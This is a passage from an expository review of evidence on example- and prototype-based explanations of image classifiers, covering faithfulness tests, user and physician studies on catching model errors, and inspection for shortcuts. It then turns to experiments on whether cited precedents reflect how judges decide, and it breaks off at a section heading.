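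Distance in the last hidden layer passed the faithfulness test, which supports the usual choice of that layer. It also retrieved a case of the right class 88 per cent of the time. Distance across all the layers failed the test, perhaps because the early layers of even an untrained network preserve much of the similarity between the raw inputs.

The best method picks the training case whose gradient is closest in direction to that of the new case, so training on either one would change the network in nearly the same way. Influence functions also use gradients, but they take the gradient's size into account as well as its direction. A few unusual cases with very large gradients can therefore appear as the explanation for many different inputs. Relative influence reduces the effect of size, and it scored much higher than influence functions.

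Hanawa and colleagues advise against using plain influence functions for explanations by similarity. The functions' low scores mean that a user who expects a similar case will often be baffled by an influential one. The estimates of influence may still be correct, since an image of a dog that helped a network to recognise a fish would fail the same-class test even if retraining confirmed its effect. A developer could avoid confusing users by displaying only influential cases from the right class, but this would leave out some of the cases that affected the network most.

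Passing the faithfulness test means only that a method's choice of cases depends somehow on what the classifier learned, so a method could pass and still miss the features that decided the answer. Liu and colleagues' second network, trained only on human judgments, would fail because it would choose the same examples whatever the classifier had learned.

### When matching answers count as correctness

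*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, a more recent benchmark that sets a lower standard. It scores prototype methods from 0 to 1 on each of nine properties and averages the results. It is meant mainly for time series, such as heart recordings, and for prototypes that represent a whole input. One property, correctness, is supposed to measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Its score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer for the input and for the prototype assigned to it.

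Matching answers are weak evidence of faithfulness because the model can give the same answer for different reasons. It might class one heart recording as abnormal because of its rhythm and another because of electrical noise from the machine. If the second served as the prototype for the first, the pair would count as correct because the answers match. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with image compression, a bird and its prototype could also get the same answer even though the display didn't show the cue that mattered.

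A training case picked at random from those the model placed in the same class as the input would always pass a test of whether the model's answers for the two match, even if the case had nothing to do with the decision. Hanawa and colleagues use a very similar test, which requires the example to come from the predicted class, but they count it as a test of plausibility.

Monke and colleagues' own results show how easily a model can score well for correctness. They trained five models with one prototype method to separate normal from abnormal heartbeats. Three scored a perfect 1.00 for correctness but 0.00 for input completeness, which measures how many clusters of training data have a prototype near their centre. Those three also had the highest validation loss, while the other two scored 0.86 and 0.96 for correctness. A model that called every heartbeat normal would score 1.00 for correctness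 with any prototypes.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that for networks with built-in prototypes, this score depends only on how well the software turns a prototype's vector back into a readable input. This is worth measuring because a badly reconstructed prototype would mislead the user about what the network compares. They also warn that a high average can hide a weakness in a single property. They present the benchmark as a way to choose explanations for user studies, not as a replacement for those studies.

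## Whether examples help people catch a model's mistakes

People who oversee a model need to catch two kinds of mistake. One is a single wrong answer, such as a missed tumour on one scan. The other is a systematic fault, such as treating a ruler beside a mole as a sign of cancer, which can cause repeated errors. A doctor has to catch a single wrong answer within minutes, usually without knowing the right one. A developer has to find a systematic fault only once, and can look for it before anyone uses the model.

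### Judging one answer at a time

Besides collecting similarity ratings, Kim and colleagues used HIVE to test whether lay people could tell a model's right predictions from its wrong ones. In their agreement task, participants saw a bird photograph and the explanation for one prediction, without the species name, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they believed the prediction was right. The Grad-CAM and BagNet explanations are heat maps.

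| Method | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The share was lowest with ProtoPNet, at 53.6 per cent, but the 50 participants' results varied too widely to rule out guessing, which would give about 50 per cent.

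Suppose a network names the right species for 80 photographs out of 100, and a person accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rates as for ProtoPNet. They would accept about 59 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones. About 85 per cent of the accepted answers would be right, a small improvement on 80. But the person would also reject about 31 answers, 21 of which were right.

Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. The agreement task can't measure how much the explanations added to this bias, because it had no version without them. Participants weren't shown the species names, so without explanations they would have had no basis for judging the answers, and the researchers compared the results with guessing instead. The explanations clearly did little to expose errors, but people might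 have trusted the answers just as much without them.

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE also hid the similarity scores, which the networks use to decide. A participant who saw that even the best match had a low score might have been more suspicious.

Participants valued the explanations even though the explanations had done little to help them find mistakes. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses, such as driving, it had to be 10.9 points more accurate.

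### Choosing among four explanations

In HIVE's distinction task, participants saw four explanations for the same photograph, each supporting a different species, and chose the one they thought was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they were right 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues ran the ProtoPNet version only on photographs that the network had classified correctly, so this result is about recognising right answers. On these photographs, someone who picks the explanation with the most convincing matches will often agree with the network. To catch an error, they would have to reject the class the network predicted and pick another.

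Participants who saw heat maps chose correctly less often when the network was wrong. With Grad-CAM, they were correct 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6 and 32.0 per cent. ProtoPNet might have shown a similar drop, but the study did not test it.

ProtoTree was harder to use even when it was right. Participants followed its decision tree almost to the end, then made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. They reached the right species 33.8 per cent of the time. The difficulty was more likely in judging whether the pictures matched than in understanding decision trees, since participants scored 86.5 per cent on a question about a simple tree.

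### Predicting an answer without judging it

Davoodi and colleagues measured how well participants could predict a network's answer from its explanation, a property called simulatability. Participants were correct 96.0 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 92.9 per cent with TesNet, 89.9 per cent with Deformable ProtoPNet and 85.4 per cent with SPARROW, but only 48.8 per cent with ProtoPool.

The test's design made high scores easy. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which a network's ten highest-scoring prototypes were enough to reproduce its answer, which excluded cases where the answer depended on prototypes that participants couldn't see.

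They also labelled each prototype with a number for its species or car model, and showed how strongly it matched relative to the best match. The instructions told participants to look at these numbers and explained that the network picks a class according to how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 41, including the strongest match, a participant can work out that the answer is probably 41 without looking at the pictures.

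ProtoPool's low score supports this interpretation. Each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, so Davoodi and colleagues gave each prototype three numbers, and counting the numbers no longer clearly favored one class.

In the same study, people could predict ProtoPNet's answers almost perfectly but accepted fewer than half of its matches. These predictions support the claim that ProtoPNet's final sum is easy to follow, at least when ten prototypes are enough, but they don't show that people can catch mistakes. When the labels add up to a wrong answer, people can predict it as easily as a right one.

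### A faithful explanation in a pilot study

If unfaithful explanations were the main obstacle, people should do better with a network such as IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part of the bird separately. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 33 people, using versions of HIVE's two tasks. In each task, every participant completed three trials with each of four methods: IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM. The networks were wrong in about half of the trials.

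The first three columns come from the distinction task, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The last two come from the agreement task. For balanced accuracy, which here averages over right and wrong predictions, guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | True species picked, network right (%) | True species picked, network wrong (%) | Network's answer picked (%) | Wrong predictions rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
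|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 57.1 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 40.8 | 53.4 |
| ProtoViT | 54.0 | 24.5 | 46.5 | 44.0 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.0 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| PDiscoFormer | 30.0 | 20.4 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 50.8 |

Participants picked the true species most often with IsoPartFormer, and they also picked the network's own answer most often with it. Tomczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that faithful explanations make a network easier to anticipate, but the evidence is thin. Participants picked the true species in 43.4 per cent of all trials with IsoPartFormer and 39.4 per cent with ProtoViT, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant.

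IsoPartFormer did not help participants reject mistakes. They believed 59 per cent of its wrong predictions, and their balanced accuracy was close to guessing. Grad-CAM, which is not guaranteed to be faithful, did best in this task. Its lead could be partly luck, as there were 99 trials per method, and the methods differed in their displays as well as their faithfulness. Still, the pilot provides no evidence that removing leakage is enough to help lay people catch errors.

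A faithful explanation may not be enough to help people catch a model's mistakes, because it shows the evidence for a wrong answer as accurately as the evidence for a right one. In one of Tomczyk and colleagues' examples, IsoPartFormer classified a common tern as an elegant tern, a similar seabird, with more than half of the evidence coming from its body. The explanation describes the decision accurately, but a person who doesn't know how the two terns differ can't tell that the decision is wrong.

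An expert could make more use of such an explanation. IsoPartFormer also mistook a Boeing 747-300 for a 747-200, which differs mainly in the length of its upper deck. Most of the evidence came from the part containing the front of the fuselage and the upper deck, while the two tail parts together contributed only 7 per cent. Someone who knew the aircraft would see that the network had relied on the right part, and could check the deck themselves. They would still need their own knowledge to catch the mistake, because the explanation would only show them where to look.

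### Neighbours that reveal the model's record

An example can be more informative if it is shown with the correct answer and the model's answer. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of display, using tables and text instead of images. This team is different from the one that invented ProtoPNet.

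Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age, education and occupation. The other half read online biographies and chose one of five professions. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a different order with a model's answer and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation highlighted the features or words that had most affected the model's answer. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases in the training data, each with its true label and the model's prediction.

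The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on 62.5 per cent of them, less often than in ordinary use. This gave participants more mistakes to find.

| Condition | Correct, income (%) | Correct, profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| With highlighted features | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| With nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |

With the neighbours, participants did better than either they or the model alone. They couldn't have achieved this by copying the neighbours' true labels, because that would have been right only 63 per cent of the time for income and 60 per cent for professions.

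In the published counts, the whole benefit came from cases where the model was wrong. Over both tasks, participants saw 130 right answers and 78 wrong ones from the model with each kind of explanation. They ended up correct on 114 of the 130 cases where the model was right, whichever explanation they saw. On the 78 where it was wrong, participants with highlighted features were correct on 31 when working alone but 16 after seeing the model's answer. With neighbours, the number fell from 38 to 34.

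The neighbours served partly as a warning, because participants had a reason to doubt the model's answer on a new case if it had got both of the most similar past cases wrong. The next table groups the model's 78 wrong answers by whether it had got each of the two neighbours right.

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Wrong answers by the model | Participants still answered correctly |
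|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

Participants nearly always avoided the model's mistake when both neighbours were misjudged, but only about a quarter of the time otherwise. None of the model's 130 right answers came with two misjudged neighbours, so there were no false alarms. However, this warning sign appeared for fewer than a third of the wrong answers.

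Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest other differences between the two displays. One complained that the coloured words led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the biography. The neighbours let people form their own view of the case first, and people could also learn something new from them. One participant guessed that a biography described a psychologist, but switched to "teacher" after learning from a neighbour that an organisation mentioned in both was connected with teaching.

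Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The gain from seeing neighbours, compared with working alone, was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only marginally significant for income (p = 0.07). Most participants had postgraduate degrees and experience with machine learning, so they may have been unusually alert to signs that a model was unreliable. No condition gave participants the model's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the neighbours would add to the answer alone. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin that disagrees with theirs, in which examples helped people decide when to rely on a model less than highlighted features did.

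The software chose these neighbours by comparing input features alone, and they had no part in the model's decision. The clearest evidence that examples help people catch mistakes therefore comes from examples that don't explain how the model reached its answer. They helped by showing how well the model had done on similar cases.

A ProtoPNet display shows a patch from a training photograph of the predicted species, but not whether the network classifies similar photographs correctly. A developer could add that information, but training photographs may not reveal the network's mistakes. A large network often classifies nearly all of its training data correctly, in which case there would be almost no errors to show. The similar photographs would have to be ones that the network had not trained on.

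### Physicians with chest images

Lay people may fail to catch mistakes simply because they don't know the subject. Physicians do, but expertise has not reliably solved the problem.

In a randomised 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Most were still in training, and 132 were radiologists. After looking at an X-ray, they received advice they believed came from an AI system. Some physicians also saw boxes around the important areas of the X-ray, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis and a statement that the system had found the two images similar. The advice was wrong for two of the eight X-rays.

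| Advice | Correct diagnoses, boxes (%) | Correct diagnoses, typical X-ray (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

The boxes helped physicians benefit from correct advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians got roughly three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either display, and the small difference was not statistically significant. With boxes, physicians also spent about four seconds less considering the advice and followed it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

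Some of the X-rays were difficult, so the advice didn't cause all of the wrong diagnoses. One showed a broken rib, which only about half of the physicians diagnosed even with correct advice. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either display was better than advice alone.

It is also weak evidence about real prototype networks, because radiologists on the research team, not a network, wrote the advice's explanations and chose the typical X-rays. The results therefore concern how physicians react to a good illustration of a diagnosis. Unlike the neighbours in Chen and colleagues' study, such an illustration gives no sign of the errors the system tends to make. It can show what a collapsed lung looks like, for instance, but not that the system tends to see collapsed lungs where there are none.

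Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested a real prototype network, Proto-Caps, with six radiologists. The network rates how likely a small lung growth is to be cancerous, from 1 to 5. It first describes the growth by attributes that radiologists use, such as how round it is and how sharp its edges are. For each attribute, it finds the closest learned prototype, and it then computes its rating from these prototypes. The display pairs each attribute with a picture of a training example, so the radiologist knows which attribute the two growths are supposed to share.

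The six radiologists assessed 36 growths, and the network was wrong about half of them. For 12 growths they saw only its estimate, for another 12 they also saw the attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw both the scores and the prototypes. An assessment counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference rating.

The radiologists were most accurate with the fullest explanation when the network was right, but least accurate with it when the network was wrong. Attribute scores alone made little difference to their accuracy on the network's mistakes, so the harm appeared only when the display also included prototypes. The radiologists' confidence in right estimates was about the same whatever the display, but their confidence in wrong estimates tended to grow as the explanation became fuller.

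Six radiologists are too few to settle the question, and Gallée and colleagues report the results as plots without exact figures. Each growth also seems to have appeared with only one kind of display, so some of the differences could come from the growths themselves. The radiologists saw a single flat slice with no medical history, whereas they normally examine lung growths in three dimensions. Gallée and colleagues suggest that these unfamiliar conditions made them less sure of themselves and easier to influence.

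Five of the six radiologists said the attribute scores helped them judge whether a growth was cancerous, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of what to look for. Their answers alone would not have shown that the explanations also made the network's mistakes more persuasive.

A Proto-Caps display could still expose an error if a radiologist noticed that one of the attributes was wrong. If the network matched a jagged growth to a prototype with smooth edges, for example, its estimate would be suspect. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, tested whether wrong attributes tend to accompany wrong final estimates. They trained a simple model to predict whether the estimate was right from whether each attribute was right, and it succeeded 94.1 per cent of the time. They call this a strong relationship, but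 the network's estimates were right 93.1 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicted "right" would have done almost as well. The 94.1 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that a wrong attribute is a useful warning.

After the reader study, Gallée and colleagues recommended using Proto-Caps mainly during development and testing. They suggested that clinics use it only to flag cancers that a radiologist may have missed. The radiologist would have made a judgment before seeing the network's explanation, but a false alarm with a convincing explanation could still mislead them.

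Results are similarly mixed for explanations in medicine generally. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies that measured whether explanations of any kind improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

### Looking for faults before anyone uses the model

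Catching a systematic fault is easier in several ways. The developer can inspect the prototypes themselves, without deciding whether a particular answer is right. Inspecting ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes at ten seconds each would take about five and a half hours. Several people can inspect the same prototypes, and only one has to notice the fault. The developer can also test any suspicion by changing images and rerunning the network.

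Tests on medical images of PIP-Net, the network from the clip-art example of the dog and the sun, show how prototypes can help people catch a model's mistakes. Its developers trained it to recognise skin cancer from a public collection in which many photographs of harmless moles, but none of cancers, include a brightly coloured plaster. A network can learn from these that a plaster means "harmless", which is useless or dangerous in a clinic where anyone may wear one. The plasters appeared among PIP-Net's prototypes, where a person could recognise them at once. For bone X-rays, inspection also revealed prototypes that responded to text printed on the image.

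The developers could then switch off an unwanted prototype by setting its weights to zero, but the network could learn the same shortcut again if training continues. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and others introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), makes the correction part of the training. A person marks which prototypes the network should forget and which it should keep. Further training then penalises the network if its prototypes respond to the forbidden patches. The person only needs to recognise that a patch, such as a piece of background, is irrelevant, and doesn't have to know which species or disease is in the picture.

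Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, in which people removed prototypes that relied on coloured squares, suggests that most people are capable of this kind of recognition. But the participants knew what they were looking for, and a coloured square on a bird is easy to spot. A developer inspecting a new medical network does not know what to look for, and its flaws are not as easy to see.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether someone should remove a shortcut they have found. Suppose a skin-lesion collection contains 100 harmless moles, 50 of them with plasters, and 100 cancers without any. A network that relies on the plasters classifies those 50 moles perfectly. If the developer switches off the plaster prototypes and the network then misclassifies five of the 50, its accuracy on the collection drops by 2.5 percentage points. The network may still be safer, because it will no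 longer classify a cancer as harmless when there is a plaster beside it. Accuracy on this collection can't measure that improvement, because none of the photographs show a cancer with a plaster.

The developer therefore needs to test whether the network is relying on the plaster or on signs of the disease. One option is to add plasters to photographs of cancers and check whether the network's answers change. If they still change after the plaster prototypes are removed, the plasters are affecting the answers through some other part of the network.

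### What inspection can miss

Some cues can't be seen in a picture of a prototype. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with image compression, no prototype looked wrong, so a developer inspecting them would have had no reason to switch any off.

Leakage can also leave much of a shortcut in place after a developer deletes every prototype that shows a plaster, because many of the remaining prototypes may each carry a little information about plasters outside their boxes. Inspecting prototypes is more trustworthy when the network encodes each region separately, though it still can't reveal a subtle cue inside a region.

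A developer who looks at prototypes also sees only what the network has learned, but some faults come from what it has failed to learn. If the training data contain few cancers on dark skin, the network may have no prototype for them. It would then miss those cancers even if every prototype it had was medically sound. To find the gap, someone has to compare the prototypes with a list of what the network should recognise, or measure its accuracy separately for each group of patients.

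A network with sound prototypes can also make a flawed decision. Davoodi and colleagues warn that a network's strongest prototype may make sense while the others reveal that the decision is flawed. For instance, a network might have a good prototype for an irregular border but give it too little weight to override several signs of a harmless mole. The pictures alone would not show this, so a developer also has to examine the weights and the answers.

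Inspection can also lead people to remove useful prototypes. A less generous reviewer than the radiologist who commented on the breast-scan network might have deleted all of its strange prototypes, including any that had captured real signs of cancer. If removing an irrelevant-looking prototype lowers accuracy on patients from several other hospitals, the prototype may have captured a real sign. If accuracy falls only on data from the original hospital, the prototype is more likely to reflect a shortcut specific to that hospital.

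All of this assumes that the prototypes shown are the ones the network learned. Baniecki and Biecek altered a PIP-Net so that its explanations hid the cue it used to answer. An inspector who relies on pictures supplied by someone else therefore has weaker evidence than one who can run the network and change its inputs.

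## Whether cited precedents reflect how judges decide

Courts justified decisions by citing past cases well before software did, and lawyers have long suspected that the cited cases are not what persuaded the judge. Experimenters have given the same case to many judges and varied the precedent from one judge to the next. This is close to rerunning a network with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a single judge.

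### How a precedent binds

Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the two sides agree on the law and dispute only what happened. A decision becomes a precedent when the court has to settle a disputed point of law. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond explains precedent with an example about trust property, which a trustee holds for someone else's benefit.

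Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away a painting held in trust, and the recipient accepts it in good faith. The beneficiary sues to get the painting back and wins. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it.

This ruling is the ratio decidendi, the part of the decision that binds later courts. Other remarks about the law in the judgment are obiter dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court normally has to follow a precedent whose ratio covers the new case, even if it thinks the earlier court was wrong.

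A court can avoid following a precedent in two ways. Some courts have a limited power to overrule a precedent, which means declaring it wrong and ending its authority. Any court can distinguish a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. For example, if the next recipient had already used the painting as security for a loan, the court might rule that someone who has relied on a gift to their own disadvantage may keep it.

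The limits on distinguishing are definite enough for researchers to model formally. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old one, add at least one more, and still support the result in the first case. The later court therefore can't let the recipient keep the painting merely because they acted in good faith. The first recipient did too, so such a ruling would imply that the first decision was wrong.

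### Stating how two cases are alike

No two cases match in every detail, so a court has to say which facts matter. In a British case from 1932, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, as something people consume, or as an article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A person hurt by a faulty kettle could rely on the case only under the last and broadest description. Later courts look to the judges' reasoning to decide which description to use.

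Which similarities matter also depends on the legal question. Lamond points out that knives are like guns if the question is about weapons, but like teaspoons if it is about cutlery.

Legal theorists disagree about what gives a precedent its force. Frederick Schauer treats it as a rule, with a presumption against making exceptions. Lamond replies that courts don't usually apply such a presumption when they distinguish cases. Cass Sunstein bases analogies on the principles that best explain and justify earlier decisions. People are often surer of their judgments about particular cases than of any general theory, so comparing cases can be a good way to find those principles. Lamond objects that courts often discuss how closely the facts match without naming a principle. For Lamond, a precedent records how one court weighed the reasons on each side, and later courts must treat that weighing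 as correct unless new facts change the balance of reasons. All three accounts require a reason for treating cases alike beyond their resemblance.

### The realists' suspicion

In the 1920s and 1930s, American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that judicial opinions hide how judges decide. Jerome Frank wrote in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, mostly begin with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Karl Llewellyn pointed out that lawyers learn two ways to read a precedent, a narrow one for precedents they want to avoid following and a broad one for those they want to use. If both readings are respectable, a judge can cite or dismiss the same case depending on which result they prefer.

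An opinion can also omit a real influence. French courts officially base their judgments on legislation alone and don't mention earlier cases. Yet lawyers regularly cite earlier cases to these courts, and Lamond concludes that judges have in substance made part of French law.

Citation patterns can't settle whether the realists were right. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) links the cases judges cite to how they decide. But judges choose both their citations and their results, so the cited cases could have caused the decisions or been found afterwards to justify them. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed experiments and field studies and found that judges tend to rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants. This shows that something besides the law affects decisions, but not how much the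 law does. To measure a precedent's effect, researchers have to assign it at random.

### One appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 50 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes by supplying ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied armed group that he knew was committing them.

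The appeal depended on one legal question, whether the general's help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed at them, so a judge who thought the law required specific direction had to reverse the conviction.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the precedent and the general's identity. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction for aiding and abetting, and the others received one that rejected the requirement. The general was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who said he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These personal details had no legal bearing on guilt. The table shows how many judges affirmed the conviction.

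| Defendant | Precedent for reversing | Precedent for affirming | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

Judges affirmed Vuković's conviction 87 per cent of the time and Horvat's 41 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred experiments. The precedent made almost no difference, with 61 per cent affirming when it supported the conviction and 64 per cent when it didn't. Law professors the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

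### What the judges wrote

All but two of the judges also wrote a short explanation. Spamann and Klöhn report that these discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but not the defendants' characters. Their *Online Appendix*, which reproduces every explanation, contains one partial exception. A judge who affirmed Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". No judge gave the defendant's character as a reason for the result.

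Twenty judges mentioned the precedent, and ten of them followed it. Two judges with the same defendant, Horvat, and the same precedent reached opposite conclusions about it. One wrote that the earlier decision "directs that the answer be yes" on the question of specific direction, while the other wrote that its language "was dicta and is not binding here". Both are ordinary legal arguments, and neither would give a reader reason to suspect that the defendant's character played any part.

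The displays in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment also gave no sign of the image compression that changed the scores. In both experiments, researchers found the hidden influence by comparing results when only that influence differed.

The comparison supports conclusions only about the judges as a group. Some of the 13 judges who affirmed Vuković's conviction would surely have affirmed Horvat's too, and the experiment can't identify them, so it doesn't show that any particular judge's explanation was a rationalisation.

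The sample was also small, and some votes are doubtful. In three cases, the judge's reasons supported the opposite of the recorded vote, probably because the judge pressed the wrong button. Correcting these votes reduces the gap between the defendants from 45 to 40 percentage points. The judges were also short of time, and one wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different if allowed the typical review time".

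The most important limitation is that both precedents were weak. Their facts differed from those of the case being decided, and judges could treat their remarks on specific direction as obiter dicta. A judge could properly decline to follow either one, so the result doesn't show that judges ignore precedents that clearly apply.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann later gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident. They varied the applicable law and, separately, which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The large effect of sympathy in the war-crimes case may therefore not extend to ordinary lawsuits, or may partly have been due to chance.

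### A stronger precedent in seven countries

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the war-crimes experiment to 299 judges to test whether a stronger precedent would change the result. The judges came from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, and included 29 of the original American participants.

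Outside the United States, the researchers added a third precedent, the tribunal's real decision in the case they had taken the facts from, with the names and places changed. The tribunal had reversed the conviction because the general had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. Judges couldn't distinguish this precedent because the facts were the same, and following it meant reversing the conviction too.

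| Comparison | Difference in convictions affirmed (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent for affirming, against weak precedent for reversing | 5 | 0.19 |
| Precedent for affirming, against strong precedent for reversing | 6 | 0.16 |
| Unsympathetic defendant, against sympathetic | 9 | 0.06 |

Overall, 81 per cent of the judges affirmed the conviction, including most of those who received the strong precedent requiring reversal. They may have been able to depart from it legitimately, because it came from the same appeals chamber they were imagining themselves on, and such courts can sometimes overrule their own decisions.

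None of the differences in the table is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent has little effect, or at least not much more than legally irrelevant influences. The second claim is safer than the first, because their 95 per cent confidence interval allows the odds of affirming to be up to four times as high with the precedent for affirming as with the strong precedent for reversing. For example, if 84 per cent affirmed with the first, as few as 57 per cent might do so with the second, a difference that would matter a great deal to a defendant.

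The researchers also tested whether precedent had a larger effect on the judges who mentioned it in their written reasons. Among these judges, the two differences between precedents rose to 10 and 11 points, but neither was statistically significant. Even this increase may exaggerate the influence of precedent, because judges may tend to mention a precedent when it supports a decision they have already made. They would then appear to follow it more often even if it hadn't changed their minds.

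Reading a precedent isn't good evidence that it influenced the judge either. The computers recorded which document each judge had open, and American judges spent a larger share of their time on the precedent than judges from any other country but one. Yet they affirmed slightly more often when the precedent favoured reversing. Precedent did affect Chinese judges' decisions when the researchers analysed them separately, even though China isn't a common-law country.

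Precedent clearly matters in some situations. Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 decision protecting same-sex marriage, including lower courts that had previously ruled the other way. But that decision cited more than 100 precedents, none directly on point. The researchers suspect that citations to such indirect precedents often have little effect on the result, and Schauer has raised the same doubt.

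### Students and a language model

The 2016 experiment gave very different results with law students than with judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with the defendant but not with the precedent, and the reverse was true for the students.

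Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. They tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the human judges, but none worked. They call it a "formalist judge", meaning one that applies legal rules without regard to who benefits.

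Posner and Saran's experiment is better evidence about GPT-4o's decisions than a well-written opinion would be, because they changed the precedent and observed the results. It doesn't show that the model's written reasons are complete, since they tested one kind of irrelevant information and another kind could change the result without appearing in the reasons. The tribunal's decisions are also public, so the model may have learned about this legal dispute during training. More sensitivity to precedent isn't always better, because the precedents in this experiment were weak enough for a good judge to reject.

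### Justifying a decision without reporting its cause

Someone can accept all of these findings and still defend judicial opinions, because an opinion is a public argument that the law supports a result. It can serve that purpose without describing how the judge actually reached the decision.

Whether a judge's legal argument is sound is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the judge reached the decision. Suppose a judge affirms Vuković's conviction out of disgust, but writes an opinion that correctly shows that the law doesn't require specific direction. The opinion justifies the conviction even though it leaves out what moved the judge. Another judge might describe their reasoning honestly and still be wrong because they misread the law.

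An opinion still has to be more than plausible. Its legal justification depends on whether the statutes and precedents really support the result, which other lawyers can check without knowing the judge's motives.

Writing a justification may also change the decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning they can't find a respectable argument for the result they first preferred. *The Heuristic Tendency in Federal District Court Rulings* (Dzeguze, 2018) notes that researchers who found that judges use mental shortcuts have suggested that writing an opinion might counteract them. The experiments are a weak test of this idea. In the seven-country study, the judges' explanations averaged only 172 words, whereas real opinions can run to many pages.

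One result in that study does fit the idea. After deciding the appeal, the judges chose a prison sentence, and the researchers randomly used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example. Judges who saw a higher number tended to choose a longer sentence, and this was the study's only clearly significant effect of an irrelevant detail. The judges had to explain their verdict but only had to type in a number for the sentence. However, a number may simply be easier to influence than a choice between guilty and not guilty.

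### What makes the justification a constraint

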